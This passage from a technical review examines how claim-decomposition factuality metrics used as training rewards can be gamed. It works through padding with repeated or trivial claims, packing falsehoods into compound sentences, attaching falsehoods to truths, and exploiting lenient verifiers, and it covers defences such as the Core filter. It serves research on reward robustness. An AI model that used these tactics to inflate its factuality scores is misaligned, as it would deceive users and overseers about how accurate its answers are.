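As explained earlier, omissions distort precision only if they fall unevenly on true and false propositions. Metropolitansky and Larson didn't check whether the missing elements were true, so we can't tell from their 44% omission rate whether precision is distorted. The omissions do reduce the number of supported claims, which matters for any reward that counts them.

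#### Decontextualisation

Judging whether a claim has enough context is subjective. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't name the court, yet a fact-checker would know which one. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore asked whether the missing context would change the verdict. For each claim that lacked context available in the question and answer, GPT-4o wrote a version that included all of it. The researchers then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. They ran the test once with Google and once with Bing.

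About four in five claims passed, regardless of the decomposer. With Google, another 8% to 10% received the same verdict in both versions, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one, as in the earlier example of the two Millers.

The remaining failures are the most relevant to a reward, because the missing context changed the verdict. Losing context raised an answer's score more often than it lowered it. With Google, 7.4% of VeriScore's claims were supported when their fuller versions were not, and 4.5% showed the reverse. With Bing, the figures were 8.2% and 4.4%. The other three decomposers had smaller gaps in the same direction with both search engines.

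Part of this gap may come from the verifier. Metropolitansky and Larson instructed it to reject a claim if any element lacked support, and a fuller claim contains more details. If the search found no evidence for one minor detail, the fuller claim would fail even if it was true. The result still matters in practice because a reward pipeline's search is imperfect in the same way and would give the shorter claim the same advantage.

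The comparison has two broader weaknesses. GPT-4o both extracted the claims and graded them, and the developers of the best-scoring decomposer designed the tests. Their hand-checked samples make the results more credible, but those samples are small.

### Variation between runs

The same decomposer can return different lists of claims for the same answer. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice, they got identical lists for fewer than half of the answers. Two lists could differ in wording and still give the same reward, though. The researchers didn't report how often the number of claims changed. In a separate check with a SAFE-based score, they evaluated one model twice on 64 prompts, and its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. That difference includes any changes in the verdicts as well as in the lists.

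A small change in the list of claims can matter when training compares only a few answers. If a second run on the same Halvik biography dropped one true claim from the list, S/(T + 1) would fall from 0.545 to 0.500. In the group of four biographies used earlier to illustrate GRPO, the Halvik biography's advantage would change from +0.025 to −0.009, so training would make it less likely instead of more likely.

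Random variation of this kind slows learning, but it doesn't push the policy in any particular direction, because over many prompts a phrasing will gain from it about as often as it loses. A policy can exploit only errors that depend on how it writes.

Amatya and colleagues also audited 300 claims from answers by six versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one without factuality training and five with different kinds. Two of the authors labelled the claims independently, and both judged that 24 (8%) were not claims at all. The sample contained equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones. It therefore had many more irrelevant claims than a typical answer, so 8% is not an estimate of the usual rate. If non-claims are mostly irrelevant, the usual rate is lower. In the Copilot answers, only about two of VeriScore's 7,475 claims were invalid. The two samples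 differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that a very low rate on one kind of text may not hold on another.

### The dispute over whether decomposition helps

Since decomposers make so many errors, some researchers have asked whether verifiers would do better with the undivided text. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this by splitting statements into atomic facts, usually two to four each, and accepting a statement only if the source document supported every fact. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models, and multiplied the cost by two to four. The paper recommended avoiding decomposition until it clearly improved accuracy.

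In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) investigated when decomposition helps. They ran three decomposers with verifiers of different strengths, then combined the scores for the claims into one verdict on the whole text. The table shows some of their results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing gives 50%. The Wikipedia statements come from WiCE, and AlignScore is the weakest of the three verifiers.

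| Text and verifier | Undivided | VeriScore | WiCE method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia statements, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia statements, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the short Wikipedia statements, two of the three decomposers raised the weak verifier's score, but all three lowered the stronger verifier's score. On the longer ChatGPT answers, VeriScore raised both verifiers' scores slightly, while FActScore, which splits text most finely, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than seven points.

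Hu and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off:

change in accuracy = A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(k_o)(1 − e)

Splitting a text into claims helps if the verifier's gain in accuracy from checking simpler text outweighs the errors that splitting adds. The average claim is less complex than the original text. However, checking the whole text carries one risk that the search returns misleading evidence, while checking the claims separately combines the search errors for every claim with any errors in the list itself. A strong verifier has less to gain from splitting because it already handles complex text well.

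To test the explanation, they joined between one and nine statements from Bing Chat answers and told GPT-4o to split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single statements, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of nine statements, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

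Hu and colleagues also read cases where the verifier judged the undivided text correctly but decomposition led to the wrong verdict. They sorted the errors into omitted context, ambiguity, over-decomposition and altered meaning. Omitted context includes missing facts and missing relationships, such as cause or contrast. Over-decomposition includes repetition and needless fragmentation.

GPT-4o then checked a larger set of lists for these errors. FActScore was much more prone to over-decomposition, and VeriScore to omission. For example, from a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, FActScore produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. VeriScore omitted the entire sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

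Poor lists of claims seem to cause much of the loss in accuracy. When Hu and colleagues had a language model review and revise FActScore's lists for the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, above its result on undivided text. The best level of detail also depends on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found in its experiments that FActScore's prompt did not split text to the level that best suited the verifier.

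Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, give more importance to the evidence. They collected 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 smaller claims, and had annotators select evidence for each one. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true. Without decomposition, its macro-F1, which gives true and false rumours equal weight, was 0.564. This rose to 0.627 when the model received each smaller claim with its own evidence and correct verdict, but only to 0.587 when it received the correct verdicts with the same block of evidence repeated after every claim. On another dataset, repeating the evidence without giving the verdicts reduced macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

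VeriScore resembles the more successful arrangement because it searches for each claim separately, but nobody selects its evidence by hand. A vague claim such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations" would make a poor search query, so poor decomposition can cause the mismatch in evidence that Akhter and colleagues warn about.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that the kind of error made on the smaller claims matters more than overall accuracy. Qwen3-14B labelled these claims more accurately than a graph neural network, with a macro-F1 of 0.569 compared with 0.458. But when they used the predicted labels to judge whole rumours, with separate evidence for each claim, the two models scored similarly, at 0.596 and 0.584. They attribute this to the network's more frequent abstentions, which do less harm than confident mistakes. The network labelled 35% of the claims "unverified",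 compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B.

The evidence for this is thin because the network's final score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Akhter and colleagues also studied wrong verdicts and kept the decomposition fixed, so their results can't show whether omitting a claim does more harm than merging claims. Caution would also do harm in a factuality reward like VeriScore's, which treats an inconclusive verdict as unsupported and so lowers the precision of a true answer.

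All these experiments ended in a single verdict on each text, which can't separate an answer with one falsehood from an answer with ten. Most factuality rewards need to rank such answers. The case against decomposition is therefore strongest for all-or-nothing rewards, which need only one verdict. For rewards based on S and T, the more useful lesson is that finer splitting does not reliably make the verdicts more accurate.

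### Error rates in ordinary text

Most of these figures were measured on text whose writers had nothing to gain from how a decomposer would split it, including Copilot's answers, ChatGPT's biographies, Wikipedia statements and tweets. The error rates are averages over the phrasings common in such text, but a policy in training can change how often it uses each phrasing.

Suppose a decomposer omits 2% of falsehoods in plain sentences and 40% of those in some unusual construction. If ordinary writers put 1% of their falsehoods in that construction, a test on their text would find an omission rate of about 2.4%. If a policy put half of its falsehoods there, the same decomposer would omit 21% of them. A low average rate therefore doesn't rule out a serious weakness, and a high one may give the policy little to exploit if the errors are equally common in every phrasing.

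The audit by Amatya and colleagues is a partial exception, because several of the models they audited had trained on signals computed from claim lists. But they did not report how many of the 24 non-claims came from each model, and their run with Chen and colleagues' reward lasted only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. So the audit can't show whether training made decomposition errors more common.

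## Repeated and trivial claims that raise the supported count

A policy can change its claim list most easily by repeating itself, because restating a true fact takes no unusual grammar and no new knowledge. Suppose it adds three sentences to the end of the Halvik biography:

> His position was goalkeeper. He was born in the 1970s. He was known to many people.

A decomposer can list a claim for each of three statements that tell a reader almost nothing. All three claims are true, so the list grows from 6 supported claims out of 10 to 9 out of 13, and precision rises from 0.60 to 0.69.

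### How a fact gets onto the list twice

FActScore and VeriScore both extract claims one sentence at a time and then join the lists. The extraction model has no record of the claims from earlier calls, so when it reaches "His position was goalkeeper", it lists that fact again. VeriScore also supplies the surrounding sentences, but this doesn't prevent the repetition because the model is still instructed to list every claim in the current sentence. The smaller extractor that Song and colleagues trained takes the whole answer as input but also processes it one sentence at a time.

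*VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that an average answer has 14 sentences, needs 14 extraction calls and yields 23 claims. Newer decomposers, such as Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify, still begin by splitting the answer into sentences.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *CORE* that repeated and trivial claims make factual precision easy to manipulate. In their example, a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times could earn a perfect score.

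Decontextualisation, which means rewriting each sentence to stand alone, can create repeated claims even when the answer contains none. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, tried doing this before splitting each sentence into claims. The rewriting adds background about the subject, and the splitting then lists that background again for every sentence. In their example, two different sentences about Quentin Tarantino both produce the claim that he is an American filmmaker.

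Surplus claims differ in how they relate to the rest of the list, and this determines what it takes to detect them.

| Kind | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | "Joren Halvik was a goalkeeper", listed twice | The wording is identical |
| Paraphrase | "Joren Halvik's position was goalkeeper" | Each version entails the other |
| Weaker claim | "Joren Halvik was born in the 1970s" | A more specific claim entails it |
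| Trivial claim | "Joren Halvik was known to many people" | It is true of almost anyone with a biography |

A simple text comparison removes only exact repeats. Weaker claims are especially common because a decomposer can produce several from one sentence. From a sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Song and colleagues' annotators noticed this overlap and trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number".

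Such a chain can also keep a sentence's score high when part of the sentence is false. Jiang and colleagues give four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held this role in 1969. If an answer gave the wrong year, only the last claim would be false, and the sentence would score 3 out of 4.

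VeriScore still lists near-duplicates. From a biography by a model that Amatya and colleagues had trained with FactAlign, it listed separate claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was "a" and "an" community leader. The "an" suggests that the decomposer cut the second version out of a phrase like "an activist and community leader". Amatya and colleagues print two other claims from the biography, that Beavers was an activist, which VeriScore accepted, and that she was active in the civil rights movement in Mississippi, which it rejected. The four claims together have a precision of 0.75, but counting the community leader claim once would lower it to 0.67.

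### Models tuned to write empty biographies

Jiang and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of how far repeated and trivial claims can raise a score. They selected 1,024 people from Wikidata, balanced by fame and region, and set aside 112 for testing. For five well-documented people, they wrote two kinds of bad biography by hand. One kind contained only trivial facts, such as "Song Kang has a name" and "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight". The other repeated a single easy fact. For the footballer Adil Rami, they wrote that he plays football in about twenty different ways, including "Adil Rami's game is football".

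With these examples in its prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote five more biographies of each kind for each person. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, on these biographies. After tuning, the models wrote in the trivial or repetitive style in response to ordinary requests for biographies.

The table shows factual precision in percent. "Normal" means Mistral without the extra tuning. The finer splitting method is the one based on Russell's philosophy.

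| Subject and metric | Mistral, normal | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 35.4 |
| Biographies, finer splitting | 53.9 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 40.5 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 70.3 | 36.0 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 72.7 |
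| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 75.8 | 80.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 49.5 | 39.5 |

GPT-2 can state far fewer correct facts about these people than Mistral can, yet its trivial biographies scored 82.2% on FActScore, while Mistral's normal ones scored 54.0%. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must be able to state at least one correct fact about a person before repetition can raise its score, whereas "exists" and "has a name" are true of anyone.

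Neither a finer decomposer nor a different metric solved the problem. SAFE discards claims it classifies as irrelevant, but its scores for Mistral rose too, presumably because a trivial claim, such as that a footballer exists, is still about the right subject. The gains were smaller for culture and geography, where normal answers already scored around 80% and had less room to improve.

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues extracted the supported claims from ordinary biographies and had GPT-3.5 make about half of the claims false. GPT-4o merged the claims into readable text, and the researchers then appended sentences from the tuned models. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher on FActScore than the clean ones. In the culture and entertainment version of the test, this took fewer than ten added sentences.

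Trivial claims would also offset false ones in the Halvik example. If the policy replaced three of the six true propositions with false ones, precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.30. Adding eight trivial sentences, each yielding one supported claim, would raise it to 11/18, or 0.61.

These results show that empty text can score well on the metrics and that a little fine-tuning can make a model produce it on request, but not that a model would find this strategy on its own. Jiang and colleagues chose the strategy in advance, wrote examples, and trained the models to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the policy would have to produce such sentences unprompted and receive a higher reward for them than for its other answers. The study also tested plain precision, whereas many training rewards include a helpfulness term, on which such empty text would probably score poorly.

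Some models do repeat themselves unprompted, however. Amatya and colleagues found that 33% of the small model gemma-2b's answers repeated some sentence at least three times. After they retrained the model with FactAlign, the share fell to 19%, even though the training signal came from a count of supported claims. In the same run, the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0.

### How Core selects claims

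Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy called Core, which runs between the decomposer and the verifier. It selects a subset of the decomposer's claims for checking, so it works with any decomposer and doesn't use the verifier's verdicts.

Core selects claims using two entailment tests. The first checks whether the source sentence entails the claim, which catches claims that the decomposer made up. The second compares every pair of claims from the whole answer, and if either entails the other, Core can keep only one. This lets Core recognise a fact that the answer restates several sentences later.

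Each claim also receives a weight for how informative it is. Core then solves an optimisation problem in which x_i is 1 if it keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it:

maximise Σ w_i·x_i

subject to x_i + x_j ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse,

and Σ p_i·x_i ≤ 0, where p_i = p − 1 if the source sentence entails claim i, and p_i = p if it doesn't.

The last condition limits the share of made-up claims. If Core keeps n claims and the source sentences entail m of them, the sum equals np − m, so the condition requires m/n to be at least p. If p is 1, every kept claim must follow from its source sentence. A lower value allows for some mistakes by the entailment model.

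#### Weighting claims by surprise

The weights are there to remove trivial claims. The developer first writes a short list of "bleached" claims that hold for nearly any subject in the domain, or has a language model write it. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues used nine, including that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. A claim's weight is its surprise given the bleached claim that makes it most likely:

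w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

where h ranges over the bleached claims and a separately trained model estimates the probability. If being famous makes it 99% likely that many people know Halvik, that claim has a weight of 0.01. If no bleached claim gives his birth year a probability above 2%, the birth year has a weight of at least 3.9.

Even a tiny positive weight would keep a claim that conflicts with no other claim. Core therefore subtracts a small constant from every weight and uses another entailment model to identify claims that follow directly from a bleached one. Trivial claims get negative weights, so keeping them would lower the total.

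If Core were applied without error to the padded Halvik biography, it would keep one of the two goalkeeper claims, keep the birth year instead of the decade, and drop the claim that many people knew him. Precision would return to 6/10.

#### Choosing between fine and coarse claims

The weights also affect atomicity. Suppose a list contains "He has excellent communication and interpersonal skills" as well as a separate claim for each skill. The combined claim entails both of the others, so Core can't keep all three. With equal weights it would keep the two separate claims, because that makes the list longer. With surprise weights it keeps the combined claim whenever

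P(combined claim) < P(first part) × P(second part).

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of weighting claims by surprise with a model that hedges by asserting every possibility. It claims that a coin lands heads, that it lands tails, and that it lands both heads and tails. Selection with equal weights would keep the first two claims, one of which must be true, and give a precision of 50%. The third claim is impossible and therefore extremely surprising, so selection with surprise weights keeps it instead, and precision falls to 0.

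Equal weights give no reason to prefer one claim over another in the chain about Michael Collins, so if the year were wrong, the score would depend on whether the solver happened to keep "He was a pilot" or the full claim. Surprise weights favour the full claim, since adding a detail can't make a statement more probable.

### Scores after filtering

The next table repeats the earlier comparison with Core switched on.

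| Subject and metric, with Core | Mistral, normal | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Biographies, finer splitting | 48.3 | 43.6 | 26.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 79.7 | 40.4 | 26.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
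| Geography, FActScore | 78.3 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 71.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With Core, normal answers score highest in every row. Corrupted biographies padded with empty sentences no longer score above the clean versions. But the scores of normal answers also fell, by 4.4 points on FActScore biographies and 12.1 points in medicine, which suggests that Core also removes supported claims from text that was not written to exploit the metric.

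Jiang and colleagues tested whether Core ranked normal answers above deliberately bad ones. They did not compare the claims it kept with human choices, because they considered a human standard for factual precision too hard to obtain. The experiments are therefore good evidence that Core counters repeated and trivial claims, but much weaker evidence that the corrected score is accurate for ordinary answers.

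Wanner and colleagues applied Core to ordinary biographies in their DnDScore experiments. With the finest decomposer, the average list shrank from 43.5 claims to 24.0, but the average FActScore moved only from 33.0% to 32.3%. The surplus claims that Core removed were evidently about as likely to be false as the rest. The covariance formula predicts this for writers who had no reason to repeat their true statements more than their false ones. The score changed most for the method that rewrites sentences before splitting them, falling from 44.6% to 40.9%.

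The number of supported claims in the first of these examples would fall much further, from roughly 14 to 8. A developer who added Core to a reward that counts supported claims would therefore have to recompute K or adjust the weight on the logarithmic term.

### Where the filter can fail

Core depends on models that judge entailment. Jiang and colleagues tried three, and the resulting scores for individual answers correlated at 0.98 or higher. But they measured this on ordinary answers from Mistral, and the models could still make the same mistakes on unusual text.

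The filter misses some paraphrases. In a biography of Dr. Dre, Wanner and colleagues found that it kept several claims equivalent to "Dr. Dre was a rapper" because the rewriting step had added slightly different background to them, making them look distinct.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested metrics that check a summary against its source document without counting claims. Appending a phrase such as "the document discusses" raised the scores of several metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. One of the affected metrics uses an entailment model. Scores from a prompted GPT-4o-mini, which judged the whole summary, hardly changed. Meaningless wording can therefore influence entailment models, though the result doesn't show that Core's would fail in the same way.

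Even with a perfect entailment model, Core can miss redundant claims because it compares claims only in pairs. Suppose a text gives Joren Halvik's exact height and birth year, and also says he "was over 1.9 metres tall and born in the 1970s". Neither of the first two claims entails the third alone, but together they do. The third claim adds nothing, but it passes Core's test if the decomposer doesn't split it.

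The list of bleached claims also has limits. "Adil Rami plays football" is trivial in a biography of a footballer, but it is surprising if all one knows is that Rami is a person, is famous and breathes. Core would give it a high weight and drop it only if another claim on the list entailed it. A developer could add bleached claims for footballers, but would then need others for chemists, rivers and diseases.

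Comparing every pair also takes many checks, since a list of 23 claims has 506 ordered pairs. But Jiang and colleagues report little overhead, because the entailment models are small and the checks can run in parallel.

### Repetition that serves the reader

A long answer may repeat claims for good reason, such as to summarize or to restate a definition before using it. Core removes repeated claims, so these repeats neither raise nor lower the score. It also removes repeated false claims, so an invented award that appears in both the body and the summary counts against the answer only once.

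Removing trivial claims can do more harm. If a user asks whether a saint was a real person, "She existed" is the whole answer. Filtering with the list of bleached claims for biographies would remove it and leave nothing to score.

A language model that reads the whole document could make finer distinctions. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web and write reports, prompts such a model to keep one version of any fact that appears in several wordings. When one claim contains another, the model should keep the more refined version unless that would lose key information. In some cases the model must not delete a claim, including one case that depends on where in the document the fact appears. Using such a prompt in a reward adds flexibility, but it also adds another language-model judgement that can vary between runs.

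*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* addresses the problem in the decomposer. One of its criteria gives a claim list a score of 0 if any claims repeat the same fact. For instance, a list would score 0 if it said that Microsoft released an AI chatbot, that Google released one, and that both companies released them. But each example covers a single sentence, so the criterion alone would not stop a decomposer from listing a fact again when a later sentence restates it.

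### Deduplication inside a training loop

Jiang and colleagues recommend Core especially for cases where a model can optimise against the metric, but they tested it only on finished text, using bad writing styles chosen in advance. A policy trained on the Core-corrected score would keep changing its style, and training would favour whatever Core missed.

A filter that ignores duplicates without penalising them can still let a policy gain from repetition. Suppose the filter misses one paraphrase in twenty. A policy that restated Halvik's position twenty times would gain one extra supported claim on average, which would raise precision from 0.60 to 0.64. The nineteen restatements that the filter caught would not lower precision.

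*AffectGPT-R1* (2025) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning for a model that names the emotions in a video or other recording. The reward ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalized and might match the correct answer. The model began to write long lists of emotional words, and the researchers added a penalty based on the number of predicted labels. A comparable penalty on sentences or claims in a biography would discourage padding, but also useful detail.

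*Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) trains a model to maintain a written description of its surroundings, and one part of the reward falls when the description contains redundant facts. A pair of facts counts as redundant if a model's score for either entailment or contradiction exceeds 0.5. Penalising contradictions would also be useful in a factuality reward, because Core can keep both "born in 1971" and "born in 1972", and the policy would then get credit if either guess were true. But the paper's reward is designed for predicting what happens next in an environment, so its results are weak evidence of how a policy would respond to such a penalty in factual writing.

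The nearest example in factuality training appears to be *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model. Its developers warn that penalizing hallucinations by the share of false claims invites reward hacking in long answers. They replace the plain count with one weighted by "semantic density", which they designed to be robust to redundancy. Like Core, this method gives claims unequal influence, but it works differently and doesn't show how robust Core's selection would be with a policy learning from it.

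## False parts inside compound sentences

Besides padding a response to add true claims to the list, a policy can keep the content the same and change only which statements share a sentence. Most decomposers process one sentence at a time, so statements in separate sentences usually become separate claims, but two statements in the same sentence may stay together as one claim. The verifier then gives a single verdict on both.

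### How several assertions survive as one claim

A sentence can assert a second thing without giving it a main clause of its own.

| Construction | Example | What may stay attached |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate clause | Halvik, who captained Norway, played for Fjordby. | The captaincy |
| Apposition | Halvik, a former Norway captain, played for Fjordby. | The captaincy |
| List | Halvik won two league titles and a player-of-the-year award. | The award |
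| Date or amount | Halvik joined Fjordby in 1990 for a record fee. | The year and the fee |

Dates and amounts are the hardest details for a decomposer to handle. A claim often can't be checked without them, but there is no sharp line between a detail that identifies an event and a further assertion about it.

Wholesale merging is not the norm in ordinary text, though. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports that VeriScore's prompt extracted an average of 2.5 or 2.9 claims from passages with two facts, and 4.2 or 5.8 from passages with four, depending on which system had written the text. These averages can hide merges, because an extra fragment from one passage offsets a missing claim from another. But they suggest that a policy could profit from merging only by writing more of the sentences whose facts get merged.

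### Packing falsehoods together

A strict verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, as the verifier prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) requires. Suppose the policy faces such a verifier and writes this:

> Joren Halvik was a goalkeeper from Bergen. He was born in 1971 and stood 1.93 metres tall. He played for Fjordby and coached in Denmark. His memoir describes the two league titles and the player-of-the-year award that he won while captain of Norway.

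If the decomposer splits the first three sentences but leaves the last one whole, it returns seven claims.

| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joren Halvik was a goalkeeper. | Supported |
| 2 | Joren Halvik came from Bergen. | Supported |
| 3 | Joren Halvik was born in 1971. | Supported |
| 4 | Joren Halvik stood 1.93 metres tall. | Supported |
| 5 | Joren Halvik played for Fjordby. | Supported |
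| 6 | Joren Halvik coached in Denmark. | Supported |
| 7 | Joren Halvik's memoir describes the two league titles and the player-of-the-year award that he won while captain of Norway. | Not supported |

Precision rises from 0.60 to 0.86 (6/7), although the biography still contains the same four falsehoods. The verifier made no mistake, and the whole gain comes from one sentence that the decomposer did not split.

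The last sentence counts as one claim that is already false, so adding more falsehoods to it does not lower precision. If the policy added there that the memoir was a bestseller, precision would stay at 0.86. In the original biography, a separate sentence with the same invention would have lowered precision from 0.60 to 0.55.

True propositions, by contrast, should be kept separate to maximise precision. If the decomposer had merged Halvik's position and his home town into one claim, precision would have been 5/6, or 0.83. The policy can benefit from this without identifying which of its statements are false. If it made most of its errors about honours, a habit of putting them into one long sentence would be enough.

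### Attaching a falsehood to a truth

A lenient verifier accepts a compound claim when the evidence supports only part of it. Packing all the falsehoods together gains nothing from this leniency, because no part of the packed claim has any support. The policy does better to give each falsehood a true companion:

> Joren Halvik, a former Norway captain, was a goalkeeper from Bergen. He was born in 1971 and stood 1.93 metres tall. He played for Fjordby, winning two league titles and a player-of-the-year award. He coached in Denmark, an experience he described in a memoir.

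Suppose the decomposer splits only the second sentence. The list then has five claims, three of which mix true and false parts. A strict verifier accepts only the other two, while a lenient one accepts all five.

| Version of the biography | S/T, strict | S/T, lenient | S/(T + 1), lenient | F1@26, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ten separate claims | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.545 | 0.333 |
| Falsehoods packed together | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.364 |
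| Falsehoods attached to truths | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.323 |

With a lenient verifier, the attached version has perfect precision, but its F1@26 falls slightly because merging the goalkeeper and Bergen claims leaves one fewer supported claim. A reward that counts supported claims therefore discourages long claims somewhat. The policy can avoid this loss by attaching each false statement to a different true one, which gives six supported claims out of six and an F1@26 of 0.375.

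Real verifiers are neither wholly strict nor wholly lenient. Let q be the probability that the verifier accepts a claim with one true part and one false part. Merging a supported claim with an unsupported one changes the expected precision from S/T to

(S − 1 + q)/(T − 1),

which is an improvement whenever q > 1 − S/T. For the original Halvik biography, q must exceed 0.40. In an answer with a precision of 0.90, it need only exceed 0.10. The more accurate the answer already is, the less leniency the policy needs.

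Attaching falsehoods thus requires the decomposer to leave the parts together and the verifier to miss the false one, while packing falsehoods requires only the decomposer's error.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used medical benchmarks to measure the effect of bundling under both kinds of rule. They studied rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Some criteria in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations, give points only if the answer does "all of the following", which resembles a strict verdict. Others require "at least one of the following", which resembles a lenient one. They split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same model grade the same answers again.

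Splitting the strict bundles raised scores by 18.9 percentage points in the conversations that contained them. Splitting the lenient ones lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the answering model and the grader. When the same graders scored six models, splitting the bundles did not change the models' ranking. But the bundles were the same for every model, whereas a policy trained on a factuality reward writes its own.

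### Evidence that verifiers accept partial support

The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* includes a sentence from a biography stating that Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons, where he received three high honours in his postgraduate studies. The decomposer returned the sentence as a single claim. The evidence described Taylor as a Fellow of the college with three high honours but did not show that he had studied there. The verifier accepted the claim, although the human label was "not supported".

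The paper doesn't count such cases, and it acknowledges that the label in this one is debatable. Splitting the sentence might not have helped, because the verifier could still accept "Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons" if it treats a fellowship as proof of attendance.

Reinforcement learning with rubrics provides much larger numbers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. A verifier checked each answer against each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

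At regular intervals, the researchers looked for criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit but that all three models on a reference panel rejected. They found 53,447 such cases and used language models to sort them by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In most of these (32.9% of all cases), the criterion required two things and the answer supplied one. In the others, the answer gave too few items or treated them too generally.

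The verifiers made these mistakes even though their prompt told them to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, with an exception for lists of examples.

The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose during training with the weak verifier, from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The mix of causes hardly changed in any run, so with the weak verifier, mistakes of every kind, including those on compound criteria, increased roughly in proportion.

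These figures show that verifiers can be lenient, but not how likely a verifier is to accept a half-met criterion. The 36.0% is a share of the mistakes, and it would be unsurprising if most criteria had several parts. The compound items also came from the rubric, so the policy could not create more of them, as it could with a claim-based reward.

A stronger verifier makes it harder to attach falsehoods to truths, but packing still increases the reward as much as before. More generally, good verdicts can't make up for a poor list of things to check, as the same study shows. After medical training with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%, and their average rating for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. The rubrics gave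 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to correctness and things it should avoid.

Verifiers also tend to choose a side when the evidence is mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four recent models on 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer "conflicting", and the prompt forbade them to choose a side in such cases, but they still chose one for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. When asked again in a fresh context, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. These results are only indirect evidence about half-true claims, because the models wrongly rejected some claims as well as wrongly accepting others, and the conflict often concerned a single assertion.

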